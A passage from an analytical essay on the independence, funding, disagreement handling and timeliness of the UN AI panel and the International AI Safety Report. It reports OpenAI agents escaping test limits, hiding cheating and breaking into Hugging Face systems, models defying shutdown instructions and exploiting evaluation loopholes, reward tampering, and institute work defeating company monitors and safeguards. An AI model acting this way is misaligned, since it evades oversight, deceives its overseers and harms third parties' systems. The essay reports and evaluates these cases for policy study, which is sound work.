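The United States has also been leaving climate organisations. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC, IPBES and the UN climate convention. Its exit from the Paris Agreement, announced a year earlier, took effect on 27 January.

The United States ended its legal obligation to submit national climate plans when it left the Paris Agreement. By leaving the IPCC, it mainly gives up influence over which reports the IPCC commissions and what their summaries say. American scientists can still write for the IPCC, because organisations as well as governments may nominate authors. The IPCC has kept working. Its dispute over the timetable began before the American order and is mostly between other governments.

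This suggests that an assessment body can survive without a powerful member, although a year is too short to judge the effect on its reports or on how seriously governments take them. The AI reports are in some ways better placed. The United States had no veto over their wording, so its refusal cannot delay a text, and it would have no treaty to rejoin if it changed its mind. A later administration could nominate an expert for the next Safety Report or support the UN panel's next set of members in 2029. Despite the vote, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first brief to an incident involving an American company.

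In another respect the AI reports are more vulnerable, because they depend on a few companies for much of their evidence. American firms have continued to review the Safety Report without their government's participation, but they do so voluntarily and could stop if the government discouraged them. Their withdrawal would hurt the report far more than the loss of one adviser.

It would be more serious if China refused as well as the United States. The two countries have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A report supported only by other countries could still inform those countries, but it would lack the backing of the two governments with direct power over most leading developers.

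## Can the authors be independent of companies, funders and the UN?

Governments cannot edit either series of reports, but the authors may still depend on companies, donors or the UN. Several members of the UN panel work for companies that build AI. The panel relies on donations, and UN staff organise its meetings and help to draft its text.

The UN General Assembly adopted rules against influence by companies, funders and the UN itself on its scientific panel on AI. Panel members must disclose their conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share an employer or other affiliation. Contributions from donors must be public. UN employees cannot be members, and the UN supplies only a secretariat. Most of these safeguards depend on disclosure, which helps only if somebody examines the disclosures and can act on them.

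### Members who work for technology companies

Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. He doubts that governments can protect the panel from the industry's influence, and points out that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two company employees on the panel: Joëlle Barral, a senior director for research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to health, humanitarian work and sustainability.

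The figure of four understates the panel's commercial ties because it covers only main jobs at American firms. It leaves out Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member with a management role at a state-owned bank. It also leaves out any consultancies, shareholdings or research grants that the professors on the panel may have.

The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one company from dominating the panel, but it doesn't cap the industry's total number of seats, so twenty companies could in theory fill all forty. The Assembly was much stricter with the UN's own staff. Although a director at Google can join, the rules exclude a specialist in AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency.

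The European Union chose the opposite rule for the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. The European Commission sought sixty experts for the panel and required them to remain independent of any AI provider. According to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, candidates may not work for a provider or have a contract with one, either when they apply or during their term. The EU has a stronger reason to be strict than the UN, because its panel helps with enforcement and alerts regulators to new risks. A biased expert could affect what happens to a particular company. The UN panel only summarises research, so bias there can do less direct damage.

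There is also a good argument for including people from companies, because developers keep much of the best evidence about advanced AI private. Someone who has trained a large model can also often tell when a published test result is misleading. United Nations University (2025), the UN's research institute, recommends that scientific assessments draw on private-sector insight while avoiding conflicts of interest.

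An assessment can draw on companies' inside knowledge without making their employees members. The UN panel could ask companies to comment on its drafts, as the International AI Safety Report does. The drawback is that official comments represent the company, whereas a member serves in a personal capacity and has to defend an opinion in front of 39 colleagues. But employees also owe their employer confidentiality, and may be unable to share the information that would make an insider useful. Having four company employees among the forty members seems a tolerable compromise, provided they stay out of decisions about their own employers and their employers' close competitors.

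Members also depend on their employers because the UN does not pay them. Its *Open Call for Candidates* described membership as a "non-remunerated position". Their universities and companies in effect donate a good deal of their time, and an employer that disliked the panel's work could ask for that time back.

Oweke notes that industry pays for much AI research, and that this funding favours commercial applications over the study of AI's effects on society. Even if none of the forty members had commercial ties, they would inherit this imbalance from the studies they summarise.

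Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They observe that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers, or people close to them, for its claims about what AI can do. The panel could hardly avoid using such evidence, but it could easily mark it, as the International AI Safety Report does by putting an asterisk next to references from AI companies. The United Nations panel lists Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign and DeepSeek's technical reports among university papers without distinguishing them.

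### Who pays for the UN panel?

The General Assembly did not give the panel its own budget. It asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions. Under the resolution, an AI developer could therefore help fund the panel, as long as the contribution was public.

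In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded by the founder of eBay. The secretariat says that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". That may be partly politeness, but it suggests that the UN's existing resources were not enough.

The report does not give the size of any contribution or separate money from help in kind, so readers cannot tell how much support Omidyar, for example, gave. Tucker and colleagues also found no information about conditions that donors had attached. The resolution calls for contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names only weakly meets that standard.

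Tucker and colleagues add that these omissions are "not evidence of capture", but they see a tension in the list, because a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. But it is hard to see who else would have paid. Poorer governments have little money to spare, and the United States and China, which have the most at stake, would have been more worrying donors than Spain.

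It is also hard to find anyone in this field without connections to the same funders. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, disclosed that it too had received grants from the Omidyar Network. Virginia Dignum, one of the article's five authors, disclosed that she had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Readers can take these connections into account because Tech Policy Press printed them with the article, and the panel could disclose its members' connections in the same way.

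Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common fund instead of earmarking money for particular work. If a government pays for a brief on child safety, it has influenced the panel's priorities even if it never sees a draft. With a common fund, the panel would choose its subjects first and then spend the money on them. This would not stop the panel from worrying about losing a donor, and with only four donors, losing one could be serious. Many small contributions would help more, as would money from the UN's regular budget, although UN money would make the panel more dependent on the UN.

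The International AI Safety Report has a simpler version of the same problem, because it relies on the UK government for much of its secretariat.

### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel released its first thematic brief, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation into the panel's funding. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it has assessed. According to Ahmed, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

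The acknowledgement matters because the UN had presented the panel as fully independent. But acknowledging a conflict of interest doesn't amount to admitting that a donor changed a finding, since people with a reason to prefer one conclusion may still judge the evidence fairly. The General Assembly expected some members to have conflicts, so it told members to disclose them.

The panel's own documents show that a private fund helped pay for its work and that the panel later assessed an incident at OpenAI. If a donor also has money in an AI company, it is reasonable to infer that the donor has an interest in what the panel writes about that company. Showing that this interest affected the panel's conclusions would require further evidence, such as a condition in a grant agreement or a passage that changed after a donor saw it.

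The brief is poor evidence for or against the panel's independence. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson of the incident was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. An investor in OpenAI is unlikely to have asked for either finding.

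Others think the panel was too lenient with OpenAI. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) instead of focusing on OpenAI's failure to supervise its own tests. In the authors' view, this presents corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and draws attention away from established rules on liability. They also object to the panel's "structural opacity".

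They have a point about emphasis, although the panel did discuss independent scrutiny and incident reporting, which would constrain companies. But researchers who have long worried about alignment would probably have written the same brief without any donors. Tucker and colleagues made a similar point in July, writing that the preliminary report's focus on frontier AI and catastrophic risk resembled the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They asked the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics, but did not question anyone's integrity.

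The UN does not appear to have announced any change to the panel's funding or disclosure rules since the investigation. The panel's findings do not need UN approval, which addresses the fear that UN officials control the text but gives readers no information about donors. The UN could address much of the suspicion by publishing the amount, conditions and date of every contribution.

### The UN staff behind the panel

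Governments wanted the UN to help the panel with administration and logistics but to stay out of its procedures and the content of its reports. Oweke mentions that UN agencies compete with each other and sometimes give advice based on self-serving interpretations of the rules. For instance, an agency that hopes to run a new AI programme would benefit if the panel found that the world needed one.

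He adds that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) to run the secretariat. They preferred to draw on an inter-agency group of UN bodies that work on AI. The resolution names that group but not ODET, though it does not exclude ODET.

ODET ended up in charge anyway. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and the preliminary report lists 21 people who worked on it:

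| Task | People | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 4, including Gill | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), the telecommunication agency ITU (2), the human rights office (2), the industrial development agency (1), the peace operations department (1) |

The arrangement partly respects what governments wanted, since more than half of the staff come from outside ODET. But ODET controls the schedule, fundraising and publicity. One advantage of having the same office raise money and coordinate the work is that an unhappy donor would probably complain to an official before approaching a scientist. The disadvantage is that the official has to ask that donor for money again the following year.

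The three people who help with drafting have the clearest safeguard. They answer to the panel for the substance and language of the text, and to United Nations University only for administrative matters. They must still keep to the secretariat's timetable and share their work with it, so UN officials can see drafts but have no right to change them.

The report does not describe a similar safeguard for the nine rapporteurs, who come from the kind of agencies that governments were worried about, or explain what they did. A rapporteur usually records and summarises a discussion, and in a group that meets online several times a week, a summary can easily become the first draft. The panel should state whether its rapporteurs write any of the text and, if so, who they answer to.

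The panel's description of the secretariat also allows it a larger role than the administration and logistics that Oweke says governments had in mind. The panel calls the role "enabling" and states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but the description includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". The panel's forty members are unpaid and have other jobs, so it is reasonable for them to ask for help with writing. The risk that UN staff will influence the content is greatest where the text concerns the UN itself, as when the preliminary report called a UN-based platform a promising option. Nothing shows that UN staff proposed that passage, but the panel could avoid such doubts by having only members draft anything about the UN's future role.

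Tucker and colleagues propose clearly separating the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, because ODET has policy goals of its own. The simplest way to do this would be to extend the drafters' arrangement to everyone who handles the text.

### Who checks a declaration of interests?

Members must disclose conflicts of interest, which the General Assembly defined broadly as financial, professional or personal interests that could affect someone's impartiality or independence. A professional interest need not involve a company. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI, according to the United Nations list of members. He has a professional interest in how seriously governments take AI risk, and most experts worth appointing will have a similar one.

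The members' declarations are not public. The resolution names nobody to judge them, sets no penalty for a false or missing one, and has no procedure for removing a member before the three-year term ends.

The members' legal status partly fills this gap. They are UN "experts on mission", a category for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. They promised not to take instructions from any government "or other source", which includes employers and donors. This promise helps against open pressure, but company scientists could still be influenced by knowing which findings their employer would dislike.

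UN regulations also govern the conduct and accountability of experts on mission. The UN would presumably have to enforce them, but investigating a member could look like interference with an independent panel. If the UN left the matter to the panel, its members would be judging a colleague.

Tucker and colleagues compare how other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. This gives outsiders less information than the medicines agency does, but it makes the committee responsible for deciding whether an interest is a problem. The leaders of the UN panel, by contrast, have to write their own rules and apply them to themselves.

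The International AI Safety Report's rules also call for openness about interests. Its chair chooses the writers and can presumably drop one who hides a conflict of interest. That is a faster remedy than anything in the UN resolution, but it puts a lot of trust in one person. A complaint about the chair would probably have to go to the UK government, which appointed him.

The panel's first brief shows why members should sometimes have to stand aside as well as disclose their interests. The brief was about OpenAI, which Microsoft has invested heavily in and Google competes with. A Microsoft employee could have a reason to play down OpenAI's mistakes, and a Google employee could have a reason to exaggerate them. There is no sign that any member did either, but the panel did not say in its announcement who drafted the brief or whether anyone stood aside. A strict rule would exclude all such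 members from most findings about leading models, which would waste their knowledge. It would be better to let them answer factual questions and comment in writing, while others do the drafting and make the final decision.

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish every member's full declaration of interests and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. Publication might put off some good candidates, especially if it covered their families or private lives. The panel could publish financial and professional interests and let the committee see the rest in confidence. At least some of the committee should come from outside the panel, so that panel members do not have to investigate people they will write the next report with.

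Tucker and colleagues assign these reforms to member states and the UN Secretariat. But the panel writes its own procedures, so it could adopt a recusal rule at its next meeting without waiting for them. It would need the secretariat to publish the donors' terms, because the secretariat raises the money and holds the records.

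## How can a report say what is known when experts disagree and the evidence keeps moving?

Experts with no ties to companies or governments still disagree about AI, partly because many of the questions are about systems that nobody has built yet. A useful record of a disagreement includes the disputed statement, roughly how many experts are on each side, and why they disagree. Both series of AI reports often record only that experts disagree.

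### Ways to record disagreement

The IPCC ties its vocabulary to numbers. When its authors can estimate a probability, they pick a term from this likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
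| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale expresses confidence in five steps, from very low to very high. Authors choose a step by judging how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much agreement there is (low, medium or high). Many findings have only a confidence level, because nobody can put a probability on them, but others have both. In 2021, for example, the IPCC concluded with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. "Likely" means at least a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies in that range, and "high confidence" means the evidence for this judgement is good.

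Neither AI series has adopted such a scale. Both use phrases such as "many economists" and "some experts" instead. In the 2024 interim report, Bengio described forecasts of a dramatic fall in demand for human labour as "relatively fringe" among economists. That is more informative than "some economists disagree", but a reader still can't tell whether it means one economist in ten or one in a hundred.

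The confidence scale would suit findings about existing systems, such as how often users get round a safeguard. The likelihood scale would be much less useful for catastrophes, because it doesn't distinguish a one-in-200 chance from a one-in-a-million chance, and a government should respond to those very differently. The confidence scale could also mislead readers about future AI systems. Evidence about them is limited and agreement is low, so most claims would be rated "low confidence", which a hurried minister could easily read as "this probably won't happen".

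A structured survey, also called an expert elicitation, avoids some of these problems by asking many people the same precise question and publishing the spread of answers. The United Nations panel cites one on productivity growth in the United States, which covered economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The median forecast for 2030 was 1.2% a year, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when experts assumed the same rate of AI progress, so better forecasts of AI capabilities would not settle the argument about AI's economic effects.

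Survey results also need careful labelling. The panel presents the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity growth in its main text, but as total productivity growth in a footnote. The second reading is much less dramatic, because total growth also includes the effect of everything else that makes an economy more efficient.

The International AI Safety Report has also recorded a disagreement by name. Its rules allow a member of the Expert Advisory Panel to have a dissent noted, and the interim report ends with a section called "Differing views". There, Ireland, whose nominee was Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, objected that the tone was "excessively negative". Neither later edition has such a section.

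Other governments learned from Ireland's dissent that at least one nominee found the report too gloomy, which they could not have learned from the report's text. But an objection to tone is hard to check. If the nominee had named a sentence, proposed a different one and cited evidence for it, readers could have judged who was right. Under future rules, dissenters could be asked to do this.

Finally, both series include general disclaimers, so contributors don't have to endorse every line. In the interim report and the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other contributors said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and a disclaimer in each added that the text did not represent the views of the chair or any other contributor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) softened this to "does not necessarily represent", which is more believable, since a chair with the final say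 over the wording presumably agrees with much of it. The UN panel's disclaimer is similar. Such statements are honest and make it easier for people with different views to take part. But they apply equally to every sentence, so they don't help readers find the doubtful ones.

More helpfully, the interim report also explained where disagreements came from. Bengio wrote that experts often judge the risks differently because they have different expectations about how far society will try to limit them, how well that will work, and how fast AI will improve in the meantime. Governments can use this explanation because two of those three things depend partly on what governments do.

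### How the wording on loss of control changed

Both series have addressed the claim that people could lose control of AI systems, on which experts disagree sharply. The wording has expressed steadily more concern.

In May 2024, Bengio reported broad agreement that existing systems posed "no significant loss of control risk" because they were not capable enough. He reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible in future systems, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Most of the evidence was theoretical. In mathematical models, many agents that plan well resist being switched off, since an agent that is off cannot achieve its goal. But in most of these models the agent's goal was chosen at random, whereas real developers have a lot of influence over what their systems aim for. A few case studies also described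 AI systems that had learned to mislead others, without being instructed to, because it helped them reach a goal.

By January 2025 little had changed. Bengio wrote that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", and described only modest progress towards the abilities a system would need to undermine human control. The new evidence was mainly about capability. Models had become much better at programming and scientific reasoning, and many companies were investing in agents. In a note he added about OpenAI's o3 model, Bengio listed loss of control among the risks that its results might affect.

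The February 2026 edition still stated that existing systems could not escape human control. But Bengio and colleagues also reported new evidence that it had become more common for models to recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it, so that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". This weakens the edition's reassurance about control, because developers and governments rely heavily on tests to show that a system can't do something. However, agents still struggled to recover from basic errors in long tasks, which supports the edition's conclusion because such systems are unlikely to evade their developers for long.

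In July 2026, the United Nations panel wrote that as systems gain more autonomy, the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly", and that existing oversight cannot manage it adequately. It cited the laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, as well as reports that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their new code. The panel reasoned that using AI this way could speed up progress and make later systems harder to control. It should also have mentioned in this passage the experts who consider loss of control implausible, since it says its job includes documenting disagreements.

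*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was about an incident outside the laboratory. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating for cybersecurity work got past the limits on their tests, tried to hide that they had cheated, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The brief calls the incident one of the "clearest real-world warnings yet" about a particular way in which people could lose control of AI. The panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. This time it also recorded the disagreement among experts. Tucker and colleagues quote the brief as saying that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible while "others dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable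 estimate exists.

Some of this change comes from better evidence and some from a change of definition. In 2024, loss of control meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced agents, even after it became clear that they were doing harm. In September 2026, it meant that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

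The second definition is much easier to meet. People stopped the agents in the OpenAI incident, so society had not lost control in the 2024 sense, but OpenAI seems to have been unable to constrain its agents reliably that summer. A reader comparing the two documents could conclude that the scenario that experts were debating in 2024 has partly come true, when the panel is also describing something milder. Both series should agree on a definition and keep to it. They could use separate terms for a developer temporarily losing control of its agents and for the world losing control permanently.

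### Do the reports understate the danger or overstate it?

A common worry about these reports is that people who have to agree with each other will drop whatever sounds alarming. The opposite worry, also common, is that a chair known to be worried about AI will produce an alarming report.

Most of the evidence that scientific assessments understate risks comes from climate science. *What lies beneath*, an advocacy paper, argues that IPCC reports err on the side of "least drama" and play down the most damaging outcomes, partly because of pressure from political and vested interests. The phrase comes from a 2013 article by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with what had happened since. They found that IPCC assessments had underestimated several important changes and that overestimates were less common. They attributed this mainly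 to the professional culture of scientists, who see restraint as a sign of objectivity and fear looking alarmist. If that is right, taking governments out of the process would not remove the bias.

Reports sometimes overstate a risk, too. The best-known mistake in the IPCC's 2007 assessment was a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too soon.

Some critics think the UN panel's July report is reticent in the same way. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, called it "toothless" and complained that 386 references and forty experts had produced only a bland conclusion. But much of this criticism is about the panel's mandate. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, so its report will disappoint anyone who wants that, even if it hasn't understated any risk.

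As for the second worry, there is some evidence that people who specialise in a risk give higher estimates of it than others do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for several months. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, and the debate did little to narrow the gap. The specialists may have known more, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried. Either way, a report written mostly by specialists will differ from one written mostly by superforecasters.

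The changes in wording on loss of control are a rough test of both worries. Yoshua Bengio chaired all three safety reports and co-chairs the UN panel, so he had a leading role in all five documents. In 2024 he had the final say over the text and used it to publish a reassuring statement about existing systems and a fair summary of the sceptics' position, so a worried chair does not always produce an alarming passage. His presence throughout also can't explain why the wording changed, although it could have made the tone of all five documents somewhat more worried.

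The theory that consensus weakens a text also fits the evidence poorly. On loss of control, forty experts from 37 countries wrote something stronger in July than Bengio's team had in February. Five more months of evidence may explain that, and Bengio took part in both, so the comparison doesn't rule out either kind of bias. But neither worry looks strong enough to justify dismissing the reports.

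Experts have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. The UN panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted", and Bengio admitted that o3 had surprised him. Statements about what AI cannot do therefore deserve less trust than statements about what it can do. This pattern doesn't prove that experts have also underestimated the danger, since faster progress can also bring better safeguards.

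Tucker and colleagues object instead that the panel's statement that no reliable estimate exists looks neutral but serves to justify concern about catastrophe. They think companies' liability for misconduct is already reason enough to act, and that relying on it would avoid a scientifically contested claim. It is hard to see what else the panel could have written about the likelihood, because an estimate would have been invented and silence would have hidden the dispute. But their argument suggests that such a report would be better organised if it separated the findings that hold whoever is right about catastrophe from those that don't. For example, both sides can accept that a company should keep its agents out of other people's computers.

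Some of these disputes are about checkable facts, and tests designed jointly by both sides might settle them. The rest will remain matters of judgement for some time.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

By the UN panel's figures, the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete double in length every four to seven months. Researchers measure length by how long a human expert would need for the task. If something doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. Over one year, this gives:

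- 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times, if it doubles every seven months
- 2^(12/4), or 8 times, if it doubles every four months

Over six years, the slower rate gives an increase of about 1,250 times (2^(72/7)), and the faster rate about 262,000 times (2^18). Six years is a realistic period for a full set of IPCC reports, because the current cycle began in 2023 and, according to Geden (2025), will end in 2029 or 2030.

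In early 2026, agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person half an hour. At the slower rate, agents in early 2032 could complete tasks that take a person about sixteen weeks of full-time work. At the faster rate, those tasks would take a person about 65 years. The second figure is not a forecast, but the gap between the two shows that a small difference in the doubling time makes long-range predictions almost worthless. At either rate, an assessment published every six years could not describe this technology usefully.

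The range also doesn't show that growth has sped up. A chart in the United Nations panel's report shows task length doubling every 6.6 months in the earlier period and every 4.6 months since October 2024, and the recent rate amounts to about sixfold growth in a year. The slower end of the range may therefore already be out of date.

This measure covers only software and research tasks, which are easier to score than most work, and a system that can handle tasks six times as long is not six times as useful or dangerous. Still, no better single number seems to be available for how fast a report on AI capabilities goes out of date.

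Every report is already slightly old when it appears. The table shows how much task length would grow between the latest evidence and publication:

| Document | Latest evidence | Published | Growth in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 International AI Safety Report | 5 December 2024 | January 2025 | Up to 1.2–1.4 times |
| 2026 International AI Safety Report | Start of December 2025 | February 2026 | About 1.2–1.4 times |
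| UN panel's preliminary report | Spring 2026 (test scores) | 1 July 2026 | About 1.2–1.4 times |
| UN panel's first brief | Late August 2026 | 21 September 2026 | About 1.1–1.2 times |

A two-month gap between the deadline for new papers and publication does little harm. The gap for the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change was about six months. The wait for the next edition matters much more. Just before the next edition comes out, a yearly report with a two-month gap has no evidence newer than fourteen months old, and task length has grown between 4 and 11 times since that evidence was collected. The teams would therefore gain more by publishing more often than by shortening their final reviews.

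Some findings stay true for longer. In 2030, developers will still be unable to recall an open-weight model, and a chatbot will still be able to raise students' practice scores without teaching them much. Figures on what the best systems can do go out of date fastest. Each should have a date next to it, preferably in the summary, where most readers will see it. The teams could also keep these figures on a web page and update them every few months, while leaving slower-moving findings to the yearly report.

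### What the September brief gained and lost by being fast

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The UN panel published its brief on 21 September, 67 days after the disclosure and less than four weeks after Fortune reported on OpenAI's technical account. If the panel had waited for its next yearly report, governments would not have had its assessment until May 2027, about ten months after the incident. Task length would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 to 5.7 in that time.

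The panel also timed the brief well. World leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, and many were already hearing about the incident from journalists and companies. The brief gave them an account from a body that neither company had hired.

As well as covering the incident, the panel's brief explains how training can produce unwanted behaviour. An AI system may score well without doing what its developers wanted (reward hacking) or interfere with the scoring process itself (reward tampering). The panel found that greater capability can help a system do these things and hide them. It also pointed out that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It is useful for an international body to report this, because a government that looked only at its own incidents would probably miss it.

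The panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, but made no recommendations. In a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the panel calls civil liability an established way to make those responsible pay for unsafe activity. The panel adds that liability is hard to apply to advanced AI, because courts would have to decide what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and who pays when the losses are too large for one firm.

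The panel gave up some of the checking that a longer process allows so that it could publish quickly. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version". Its web page gives two slightly different titles for the brief, and the press release prints the same sentence twice in a row when quoting a panel member. These slips are harmless, but they suggest that nobody had time for a careful final reading.

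The lack of outside review is more serious. The panel's announcements do not mention any. The International AI Safety Report goes through two rounds of it, and even Bengio's short key update of November 2025 credits the Expert Advisory Panel with technical feedback. The panel could send a brief on a single incident to five or six outside specialists for a week without the brief losing much of its value.

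Review matters more for a brief like this because it relied on so few sources. The panel used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026), a notice of METR's report, states that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the results, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. An outside investigation is far better than a company's own account, but three people could not have examined everything in six days on site, and the panel had no power to demand more.

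The panel also explained in the brief that it used words such as "goal", "seek" and "cheat" as shorthand for the agents' observable behaviour, and that they did not imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues think the panel did not keep to this. They cite a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward" for the benefit of the group, and another that compares the agents' written reasoning to a pattern from human psychology. In their view, the text a model writes shows only what output is plausible given its training and input, so nobody should read intentions into it.

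They are right that "willingly" goes further than the evidence, and an outside reviewer would probably have cut it. But they are too certain of their own position, because researchers still disagree about how far a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. The panel's July report was more careful and called this kind of reasoning a promising way to look for hidden dangers, as long as it is faithful to what the model is doing. The September brief needed the same caution. It makes little difference to Hugging Face whether agents have minds, but anyone who wants to predict what agents will do next needs to know whether their written reasoning is reliable.

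The press release is even less cautious than the brief. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a sweeping conclusion to draw mainly from one incident, particularly one in which, by the panel's own account, somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel did point out that AI agents with misaligned goals had been observed in other cases too. But many journalists and officials will have read only the press release, so its wording needs at least as much checking as the brief's.

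The panel promised to post updated versions of the brief at the same address and to list the earlier ones, so readers can see what has changed. Tucker and colleagues published their criticism fifteen days after the brief came out. If the panel invited comments for a month after each brief and published its replies with the next version, governments would get an early warning first and a checked text soon afterwards. Until then, officials should treat the brief's account of the incident as fairly reliable and its broader conclusions about AI agents as provisional.

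## What can AI safety institutes contribute to agreement?

Neither report series includes original testing. The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts and one short outside investigation. AI safety institutes, which are government-backed, do test models, so they can supply evidence that doesn't come from a developer. When several institutes test the same model, they can also work out why their results differ, which someone comparing published papers can rarely do.

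### What the institutes have that report authors lack

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. Its staff write their own test questions, run AI agents on simulated computer networks, and work with specialists who try to break models' safeguards.

AI safety institutes also see some models before the public does. UK AISI lists two pre-release tests, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, that it ran with its American counterpart in late 2024. In 2026 it tried to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use on their own systems. Few academics would get to see those monitors.

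The institutes can also speak directly to their own governments. UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff can warn ministers about a model as soon as they have a result. Warnings in a report have to wait until it is published, and may then go unread.

### The network and its new name

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026.

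In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a return to the science of measurement. The trade press focused mainly on the removal of the word "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

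The narrower purpose may have helped to keep the United States in the network. On 12 February 2026, the day the American delegate voted against the UN panel's members, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed the testing practices the network had agreed on. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published the same list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The Trump administration seems to object much less to technical cooperation than to bodies that might lead to global rules.

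### First-hand test results

In December 2025, UK AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of two years of testing. The report combines results for models released up to October 2025. The institute usually ran each task ten times per model. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. Between 2023 and 2025, the success rate on tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60%. The institute found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. It also found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested.

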